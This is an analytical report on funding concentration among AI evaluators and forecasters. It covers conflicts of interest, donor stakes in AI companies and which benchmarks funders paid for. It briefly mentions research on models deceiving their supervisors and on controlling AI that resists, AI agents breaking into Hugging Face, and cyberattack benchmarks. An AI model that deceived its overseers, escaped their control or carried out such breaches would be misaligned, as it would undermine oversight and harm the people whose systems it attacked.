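# Funding concentration and the independence of AI evaluation and forecasting

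## What does independence mean for an AI evaluator or forecaster?

People who build, buy, regulate or invest in artificial intelligence rely on others' judgments of what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. Most of these judgments come as benchmarks, forecasts or risk assessments. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. A forecast gives a date or probability for a future event, such as an AI system doing the work of a human researcher. A risk assessment covers how likely a system is to cause serious harm and whether its safeguards are good enough. Philanthropic donors, governments and AI companies pay for much of this work, and each has some stake in the results.

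*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) traces who acts on evaluation results. Developers adjust their training in response to benchmark scores, and customers use the scores as a stand-in for qualities they cannot check. Regulators watch leaderboards and technical reports, and investors, foundations and government agencies direct money towards the high scorers. Some developers have tied their release decisions to the results of capability tests, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them.

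Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose models. When they release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which reports the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Most of those tests are the company's own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and classed 68% as internal. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the company that test the system or review the company's safety claims, account for a much smaller share. One of them is METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents and publishes its work for the public, governments and companies.

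The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives three reasons for bringing in outsiders: to confirm a company's claims, to add independent methods and to supply expertise. If the outsiders were bound to agree with the company, only the third reason would still hold. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) likewise argues that an outside auditor without independence merely duplicates the work of the firm's internal auditors.

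### What an independent assessor must be able to do

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which the evaluators use their own judgment about methods and interpretation, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the resources for testing. It also requires that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests, and have the means to keep doing so.

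Practical conditions affect an evaluator's independence, as in a 2025 joint test of AI agents by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and co-authored the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running a model. It is unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined, evaluators who controlled a test's design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent.

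Forecasters need much less equipment than evaluators. They can often work with just public data and time, so the pressure on them probably comes more through salaries, grants and professional standing than through access to models.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outsiders who work inside a company, sets a minimum that readers can check more easily: evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the result. Evaluators can meet these conditions and still hold opinions about AI. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) accept that evaluators will have such views and values, and ask only that these do not determine the findings in advance.

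### Conflict of interest and bias

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where the political philosopher Dennis Thompson set it out in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). A conflict exists in conditions where professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a study, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as financial gain (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003).

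In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine revised Thompson's definition of a conflict of interest in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. The committee referred to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, where Thompson had referred to a tendency. On this reading, a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it, so pointing one out is a judgment about the situation rather than the person in it.

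A contract or a shareholding is enough to establish a conflict of interest. Findings are biased if they differ systematically from what an assessor without that interest would have reported. Bias is hard to establish because it requires a comparison with that assessor's report, which usually does not exist. Medical researchers get around this by comparing many industry-funded studies with many that industry did not fund. The tendency they measure, for industry-funded studies to favour their funders, is called the sponsor effect.

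The National Academies committee gave two reasons to consider professionals' finances, though professionals often object that people should judge only their work. First, readers can rarely judge the work themselves, and those who can may do so only after the damage has happened. Second, many decisions are close calls in which a competent person could defend several choices, so people have to rely largely on their trust in whoever made the decision.

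Some conflicts of interest are more serious than others. The committee judges how likely undue influence is by the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the professional has. AI evaluators have a lot of discretion, because they decide how hard to push a model to reveal an ability, how many attempts to allow and what score should count as dangerous, and the field has few settled methods to hold them to. The committee also held that a conflict can be worth tolerating. For example, a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery might help to design an early trial of it, because their involvement may be necessary to ensure that the product is used safely and correctly.

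### The ties that can compromise independence

Fees are the most visible tie between evaluators and the companies whose models they test. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biosecurity risks, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other engagements. It discloses which engagements are paid and refuses any payment that depends on the results. That rule doesn't remove the incentive to please a company in the hope of another contract. Financial auditors face the same incentive. Clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, as Moore and colleagues note, and some auditors discount the first audit in the hope of a profitable relationship later.

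Donations give more protection while they last. Adan and colleagues treat grant money as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will. They treat free computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. When a grant comes up for renewal, a group with one main donor faces roughly the same pressure that an auditor with one large client faces every year. A government institute also faces this pressure, because ministers set its next budget and may want their own country's AI industry to do well.

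Shares tie an assessor's wealth directly to the company's value. The National Academies committee gave the example of equity in a small biotechnology firm, which can rise sharply or become worthless on the result of one clinical trial. A single AI evaluation would probably change a large company's value much less, but an evaluator who owns stock still has a reason to want the release to go smoothly.

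Evaluators can do without a company's money more easily than without access to its models. They can turn down a fee, but they cannot test an unreleased model unless the company lets them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier AI companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, write that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel an implicit pressure, even without a threat, to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access.

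An evaluator's past jobs and hopes of future ones can also affect independence. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies they assess. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore argues that a blanket ban on anyone with earlier connections to a developer is likely to be impractical and undesirable, and puts more weight on disclosing and managing those connections proportionately.

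Secondary interests include not only money but also the wish for recognition and promotion, which the US Office of Research Integrity says is present throughout academic research. Conflict-of-interest rules focus on money mainly because it is easier to count and regulate fairly. The National Academies committee stated explicitly that money does not necessarily corrupt more than other motives do.

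A financial tie can also bias an evaluator in a less obvious direction. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can profit from alarming results, because a test that shows a model is dangerous at hacking also shows that it is capable. A developer might therefore welcome such results, and so might a donor who worries about catastrophe. Anyone who wants to show that funding biased an evaluation first has to say which direction of bias they would expect.

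### Where a funder can act

The agenda effect is a funder's influence over what researchers study, as distinct from what they find. For example, a company, foundation or ministry that pays for a study of whether an AI model helps amateurs break into computer networks could instead have funded a study of fraud against pensioners or errors in welfare decisions. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since late 2025) openly made this kind of choice when it invited proposals for better capability evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues argue that current plans for independent verification in the United States concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect more common harms. Even if they are right, every study of catastrophic risk could still be sound.

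Next the funder chooses who does the work. The design comes after that, and small decisions matter, such as how many weeks the testers get, how many attempts each amateur makes, and whether the model runs with its safety filters on. Testers are more likely to find nothing if the test is short and the model is filtered. SecureBio asks for versions without safety filters or safety training so that it can see what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards.

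Evaluators also have discretion in how they interpret results. If 12 of 50 amateurs succeed with the model and 8 of 50 succeed without it, an evaluator could accurately report either that the study found no statistically significant difference or that success rose by half. Each summary alone would give readers a different idea of the risk.

Finally, a funder can delay, trim or prevent publication. SecureBio lets developers see its reports beforehand and mark confidential business information, but does not let them remove unfavourable findings. Where disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its results out of context.

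A good contract can protect a study's design, interpretation and publication from the funder's influence. It has little effect on the choice of question and grantee, because the funder has usually made both choices before negotiating a contract.

### Selection by funders

Choosing grantees who already share the funder's outlook can skew a whole body of work without changing anyone's conclusions. Suppose ten research groups honestly estimate the probability of some AI disaster at 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 30, 40 and 60 per cent, an average of 18.1 per cent. If a donor who thinks the danger is grave funds only the four groups with the highest estimates to continue, the average of the funded work becomes 37.5 per cent. If a company that thinks the danger is slight instead funds only the four with the lowest, the average becomes 2.75 per cent.

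Editorial control does not help here, because nobody interfered with the text. Disclosure helps only a little, because readers learn who paid for the four reports but not what the other six groups would have written.

This kind of selection is also common outside AI. Moore and colleagues mention interest groups that "preselect" the research they present as independent, and companies that have good reason to pick auditors who are likely to approve their accounts. The selection can be innocent, since funders back people whose reasoning they find convincing. The funder's view may also be correct, and the invented example doesn't show which average is closest to the truth. But if a donor picked four groups because they already thought the danger was grave, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

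### Moral seduction

Selection doesn't change each researcher's judgment, but Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman examined how judgment itself shifts. They wrote after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. They rejected the idea that most compromised auditors knowingly sell their opinions. Instead, they argued that pressures build up gradually and most professionals never notice that they have begun to slant their conclusions, a process they call moral seduction.

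Several psychological habits combine to produce this. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more harshly. They are also readier to approve someone else's self-serving proposal, as auditors do, than to make one themselves. Auditors then become increasingly committed to their earlier decisions. In the first year, an auditor lets through a practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the auditor overlooks a practice slightly past the edge because objecting would undermine the first decision. By the third year, the auditor is endorsing a clear violation to avoid admitting the earlier mistakes, and by the fourth, auditor and client are hiding the record together.

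If this is right, searching for documents that show corrupt intent will mostly fail, because no one had such an intent to write down. Sincere denials are also weak evidence against bias. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which affiliation with an interested party shifted people's judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments were consistent with their public statements, which suggests that they believed what they said.

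The evidence from real audits is weaker. Some studies found that large consulting fees biased auditors, but others dispute this, and Moore and colleagues concede that they had only indirect evidence on whether the client's power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality. Their critic Nelson wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk. Their reply concerns how to act under uncertainty and does not establish how large the bias is.

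The account gives reason to suspect that AI evaluators are biased in this way, but it does not establish that they are. It suggests that someone who reviews a company's own risk report may be more exposed to bias than someone who designs and runs a test from scratch, because the reviewer, much like the auditor, approves or rejects another party's proposal. The theory also applies to more than company money. People who must justify themselves to a powerful audience with well-known views tend to drift towards those views, and that audience can also be a major donor or a government department.

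### When assessors share an outlook

When ten groups agree, the chance that they are all wrong depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026) that evaluators and company staff often share professional networks and similar schools of thought about AI risk, which could produce a "monoculture". A common funder, common data or common methods could have a similar effect.

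Some simple statistics show how much this matters. Let N assessments each have an error with variance s², a measure of how widely the errors scatter, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of their average adds up N terms of s² and N(N − 1) terms of rs², and divides the total by N². This simplifies to

s²[r + (1 − r)/N].

If ten groups have uncorrelated errors (r = 0), the variance of their average is 0.1s², a tenth of a single group's variance. If r = 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.55s², so the ten groups provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones (1/0.55 ≈ 1.8). The value 0.5 is illustrative, not an estimate of the correlation among AI evaluators or forecasters.

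Adding more groups of the same kind barely helps, because the variance falls towards rs² as N grows but never below it. At r = 0.5, even a thousand such groups would be worth no more than two independent ones. With ten groups already, an eleventh with the same outlook lowers the variance from 0.55s² to about 0.545s², while one whose errors are unrelated to those of the other ten lowers it to about 0.46s², even with no extra weight in the average.

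## Who pays for this work, and how concentrated is the money?

If sharing a funder can lead assessors to make correlated errors, the number of separate funders matters as well as the number of evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traces each evaluation it maps to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of these evaluations, 68% were internal. The remaining 166 or so amount to a little over two per system card.

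The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and in some cases the developers help fund them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes a small field, naming four specialised private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

The mapping also included a test of whether the funding was more concentrated than chance would produce. Such a test generally reassigns funders to evaluators at random many times and measures the concentration each time. If the random networks are almost never as concentrated as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. The real network was significantly more concentrated, with a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurring across it. The test doesn't show what caused this concentration. A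 few donors may have pushed everyone else aside, or only a few may have been interested.

The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. The true concentration could be higher if undisclosed money comes from the same sources, or lower if it comes from many others. Companies also decide which outside tests their system cards cite. The 68% comes from a count of evaluations in which an afternoon's benchmark run counts as much as weeks of expert testing, so it is weak evidence of how spending divides between companies and outsiders.

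### How evaluators pay for their work

METR gets nearly all its income from donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors convened by the conference organisation TED that includes the Gates Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that it received about $17 million of a $38 million award. METR's *Updates* for August 2026 report commitments of around $71 million in six months.

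METR names more than a dozen supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. The list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether one donor supplies most of the money.

METR takes no funding from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* rules out gifts made by frontier company employees or at their direction. But METR uses what it calls "significant" free tokens from the companies. Tokens are the fragments of text that companies charge for when people use their models, so free tokens are a gift in kind. If a company withdrew them, METR could still pay the normal price to use that company's public models.

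Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people supervising them, takes fees from companies whose models it evaluates. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs. Fees are a more obvious tie than free tokens, but not always a stronger one. A client that supplies a tenth of an evaluator's revenue probably has less influence over it than a company that provides the free access on which all its research depends. To judge this influence, readers would need to know each company's share of the evaluator's income and the value of anything it provides for free.

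Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI and builds benchmarks, is funded by both grants and contracts. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid and unpaid work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned. Its other partners include the investment firm Bridgewater, an electricity research institute, the European AI Office, the UK's technology ministry and METR. Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, and spends any profit mainly on its public research. It asks for full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

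Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these investments would gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. That may be sensible insurance for a research budget, but it also gives an organisation that publishes data on AI progress a financial interest in the industry's success. The disclosure doesn't give the size of the holdings.

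Government institutes depend on public budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, exists to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. Public money spares such a team from looking for clients or donors, but it doesn't guarantee that the team can compete for staff. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that government institutes in several countries have struggled to recruit and keep people. Berger's organisation funds private alternatives, so he is not neutral on that point.

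*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four arrangements: governments can develop evaluations themselves, work with contractors, leave the job to third parties funded by grants, or leave it to the AI companies. One evaluation can fall under several of these, and private donors are paying for some tests that a regulator will use. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force testing AI manipulation on behalf of the European AI Office. It is also paying the research group FAR.AI to develop evaluations for the same office.

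### Measuring concentration: Epoch AI's donors

Epoch AI publishes the amounts of most of its larger donations, which makes it possible to calculate how concentrated they are. Economists often use the Herfindahl index for this, for example when regulators consider whether a merger would leave a market with too few competitors. Each funder's share of the total is squared, and the squares are added:

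H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With a single funder, the index is 1. With N equal funders, each share is 1/N, and the index is N × (1/N)² = 1/N. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. Suppose an evaluator has four donors, one giving 70% of its funding and the others 10% each. The index is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, so the funding is as concentrated as if it came from about 1.9 equal donors.

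The table applies this to every donation with a published amount on Epoch AI's list as of November 2026, going back to June 2022.

| Donor | Total given | Share | Squared share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.58% | 0.9136 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.29% | 0.0002 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.20% | 0.0001 |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.80% | 0.0001 |
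| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.40% | under 0.0001 |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.33% | under 0.0001 |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.20% | under 0.0001 |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.20% | under 0.0001 |
| **Total** | **$50,056,707** | **100%** | **0.914** |

Coefficient Giving supplied about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million, or 96%, and seven other donors supplied the rest. The index of 0.91 is equivalent to 1.1 funders of equal size, so the money is almost as concentrated as it would be with a single donor.

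A single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 makes up 45% of the total, but funding was already concentrated before then. For donations listed before that month, Coefficient Giving's share was 93% and the index was 0.87. Funding was most varied in 2025, when five other donors gave almost $1.4 million between them and Coefficient Giving's share was 86%.

These figures leave out a Schmidt Sciences gift with no published amount, and donations below $70,000, which Epoch AI doesn't list individually. They also leave out all contract income, for which Epoch AI names the clients but not the sums. Including contracts would lower Coefficient Giving's share of the combined income, to about 80% if they had brought in $10 million over the whole period. Its share would fall to half only if the missing income were about $45.6 million, which seems unlikely because Epoch AI describes grants and donations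 as most of its funding.

The index measures how much an organisation would lose if one funder left. A government institute financed entirely by one treasury would have an index of exactly 1, and Epoch AI is almost as exposed. A high index doesn't by itself make an organisation less independent than others. The index doesn't distinguish a donor who would withdraw money after an unwelcome finding from one who never would.

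### Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding

*AI safety funder bulletin* collects figures on philanthropic funding of AI safety as a whole from 11 grantmakers. It puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million in 226 grants, based on public grants data from two Coefficient Giving funds. The other listed funders gave between $141 million and $154 million, depending on how one counts two with incomplete reports. Coefficient Giving therefore gave 72% to 74% of the listed total. The Herfindahl index for the whole list is about 0.55, the same concentration as if 1.8 funders of equal size had given all the money.

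This estimate is rough. Many of the other funders' figures are guesses from public statements, and some money appears twice because one listed funder gave it to another. Coefficient Giving also makes grants that it doesn't publish. The list leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams, so Coefficient Giving's share of all spending on AI safety must be lower. The estimate also covers more than evaluation, because AI safety grants pay for technical research, policy work and training too.

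The commentary *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives a much lower estimate, 30 to 40% of all tracked funding since 2017. It covers a longer period and money from any source, which could explain some of the difference. But it describes the same $336 million first as Coefficient Giving's AI safety money and later as its giving to all causes, so the estimate deserves less weight than one based on the grants data.

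Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, account for "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy. It asked other donors to correct its blind spots. For example, it had been slow to recognise that more capable models were making technical safety research more valuable, while a smaller fund was already paying for that work.

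Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees want no more than a minority of their money to come from one source. If a grantee sets the limit at half, it can accept another dollar from Good Ventures only after raising a dollar elsewhere. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match, because each outside dollar allows it to give about one more. A group can therefore be short of money even when its main donor is willing to give more. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker mentioned this problem in the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, and added that money from other sources is scarcer.

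*2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. This diversity of donors helps grantees less than it might, because the same small group of staff still advises on who gets the money. The recruitment post estimated that a new AI grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

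Relying on a few large grants can make an organisation's income vary widely from year to year. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to resist, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to tax filings cited in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, drawing on its reserves. The filings don't show why the donations stopped, but an organisation that receives several years' funding at once can report almost no revenue until its next grant. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $36 million. The following July, after AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Redwood and one other outside group to analyse the breach.

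The field's money may become less concentrated in 2026. The bulletin forecasts about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. On those estimates, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to about 56%, and funding would be as concentrated as if 2.7 funders gave equal amounts. However, the OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its grants would make the field more dependent on the value of an AI company. An OpenAI co-founder also runs the foundation's work on AI resilience, which includes model safety.

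### Donors who own parts of AI companies

Several of the largest older donors have such stakes too. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and served as a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces much of a *New York Times* report that Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from a sale. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

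Transferring the Anthropic shares to a nonprofit deals with one secondary interest, personal enrichment. If the nonprofit kept the shares, it still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. The nonprofit hasn't been publicly named, so outsiders can't check whether it funds groups that evaluate Anthropic. Moskovitz told the *Times* that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, which is some evidence that he isn't trying to protect the company's sales, but he still has a conflict of interest.

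Coefficient Giving has investments in AI and biosecurity. In October 2026 it committed future equity from them to a charity that distributes mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Such a commitment weakens the link between the investments and Coefficient Giving's AI grants, because money promised to malaria prevention can't later add to its AI budget. It doesn't remove the link, since Coefficient Giving presumably still wants the investments to do well so that its gift is large.

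Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president while he was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy. A 2024 profile on METR's website, *Holden Karnofsky*, disclosed the marriage and his financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job there had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but it also found no mechanism that would prevent such influence.

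Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and is an observer on its board. He also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports both METR and Epoch AI. The fund recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the $34 million total at 86%. METR's ban on gifts from frontier company employees doesn't cover investors such as Tallinn, although his shares could give him at least as much reason as an employee has to care what evaluators report.

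Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' safety practices and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has also cut the company's score from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. This doesn't show whether the ratings are biased, since Anthropic could deserve both the first place and the lower score. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* mentions no sale or transfer of Tallinn's stake in Anthropic and says that SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. Tallinn's stated priorities go against his financial interest, since they include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, most of which would probably cost Anthropic money.

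Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 greatly enlarged these interests. The company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches employees' gifts of equity with more shares. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027.

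The pledges cover all charitable causes, and the founders might give little of the money to AI evaluation, but even a small share would change the field. One per cent of the founders' $112 billion is $1.1 billion, more than Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next wave of safety funding to the same listings. Coefficient Giving is likely to handle some of the new money. Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives, but Berger says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and Pollard reports that Berger doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to dominate.

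The founders lose their personal claim on their shares when they give them away, but until then the value of the promised gift depends on Anthropic's share price. An evaluator who expects a grant from that money has a reason, though a weak one, to hope that the price holds. METR's rule bars direct gifts from Anthropic's staff. It is less clear whether the rule covers an employee's gift to a multi-donor fund whose managers then choose METR on their own, since the employee would have neither made nor directed the final donation.

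## Which tests exist because a funder wanted them?

A grantmaker that supplies most of a field's donations can influence the field's tests just by announcing what it will pay for. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of agents, which are programs that let a language model act, for example by browsing the web or running code. It made $25 million in grants before the call closed in July 2024.

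Open Philanthropy hoped to narrow a disagreement among experts about AI agents. Some expected agents to outperform professionals at almost every task within five to twenty years, while others expected modest effects in a few industries. Most existing benchmarks were sets of self-contained questions, so neither camp could tell from a high score whether a model could do a job or commit a crime. Almost no benchmarks measured progress towards the extreme capabilities that worried Open Philanthropy.

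In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy favoured realistic tasks, the hardest of which would have serious consequences if a model could do them. It also wanted scores to rise gradually, so that researchers would see a dangerous ability coming. Its examples of how difficult the hardest tasks should be included the tests in Anthropic's safety policy, which would take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic therefore influenced the funder's standard without paying for anything. Open Philanthropy also gave METR's task suite as an example of eligible work. It disclosed that Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, was married to Paul Christiano, the founder of the organisation where METR began.

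The call for agent benchmarks excluded tests of models' values, ethics or fairness, and tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests. Broader studies of how language models affect the world belonged to a companion call, which Coefficient Giving closed after awarding $2 million in grants. Agent benchmarks received 12.5 times as much. These exclusions applied to one call and don't show that the donor refused to fund such work elsewhere.

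### What the 2023 call paid for

The table lists ten of the grants, which total $14.5 million, or 58% of the call. The largest is Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*. The next two, Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* and *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, paid for tests of hacking.

| Recipient | Amount | What the benchmark tests | Grant record |
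|---|---:|---|---|
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | Biology research | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Hacking | Good Ventures |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Hacking | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Evaluating, repeating and conducting research | Open Philanthropy |
| Princeton University | $863,143 | AI research and development | Open Philanthropy |
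| University of Illinois | $800,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $547,452 | Web tasks of engineers, managers and accountants | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge in America | $517,693 | Data science | Open Philanthropy |
| Straumli | $400,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |

The five grants for hacking and cybersecurity total $7.9 million, nearly a third of the call's funding. The Princeton grant went to a project led by Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Open Philanthropy therefore funded at least one person who didn't share its expectations, though it chose the subject his group would measure.

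FutureHouse, a nonprofit, used its grant for a benchmark, LAB-Bench. Rodriques (2024) announced 2,457 questions in eight categories and described them as a way to measure progress towards FutureHouse's own goal of automating scientific research. The test therefore served both a donor worried about dangerous capabilities and a developer trying to build better AI scientists. Open Philanthropy had considered the risk that the benchmarks it funded would speed up dangerous AI, and judged that the benefits were larger. The announcement came only four months after the grant, so some of the work may have started without that funding.

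Governments soon used tests that the call funded. According to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, the UK and US institutes ran LAB-Bench and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Claude matched or beat human experts in two of five LAB-Bench categories. Anyone can run the LAB-Bench questions on a model with a short command by using Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, a version for the UK institute's testing software.

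Developers of other safety benchmarks are often less sure that anyone uses their work. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, and found that they often didn't know whether others had adopted their tests. Those in industry based their own safety decisions on internal attack exercises, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a funder guided by what government testers need may bring a benchmark users as well as money.

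### The narrower call of 2025

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for better capability evaluations. Its 2023 call had covered office work and general science, but new benchmarks now had to measure abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe. The funder listed AI research, cyberattacks, quickly mastering hostile environments and undermining human oversight. It wanted tasks that would challenge the world's best experts, probably for days. Models had already reached the top scores on some older tests, and the funder wanted a high score to be strong evidence of danger.

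The list of abilities drew on work by Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic. This ties the donor's priorities to a company whose models the tests would measure, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's interests shaped the list.

The call also offered money for research on how to evaluate models and for ways to give outsiders secure access to them. A week before the deadline, a member of the funder's staff wrote in *Evals projects I’d like to see* that the funder had received many strong proposals for catastrophic-risk benchmarks, but that easy opportunities remained in the other two areas. Offering money evidently doesn't guarantee enough good proposals. Applicants also need the skills, and for work on access they may need a company's cooperation.

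### Government and company programmes

The UK AI Security Institute has also invited outside proposals for evaluations of extreme risks, and it builds its own tests. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated networks, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each doubling of the computing power spent on an attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount. The government funded, built and used this test, so its influence on the choice of subject is much clearer than Open Philanthropy's influence on LAB-Bench.

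AI companies pay for outside work through the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. The Forum, which has six member firms, reports allocating more than $10 million and says it focuses on large-scale risks to public safety, especially cyber risks. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* listed tests for the company's own AI Safety Levels among its top priorities. These levels determine which safeguards Anthropic applies to a model, so outside evaluators who took part would help run a policy the company wrote.

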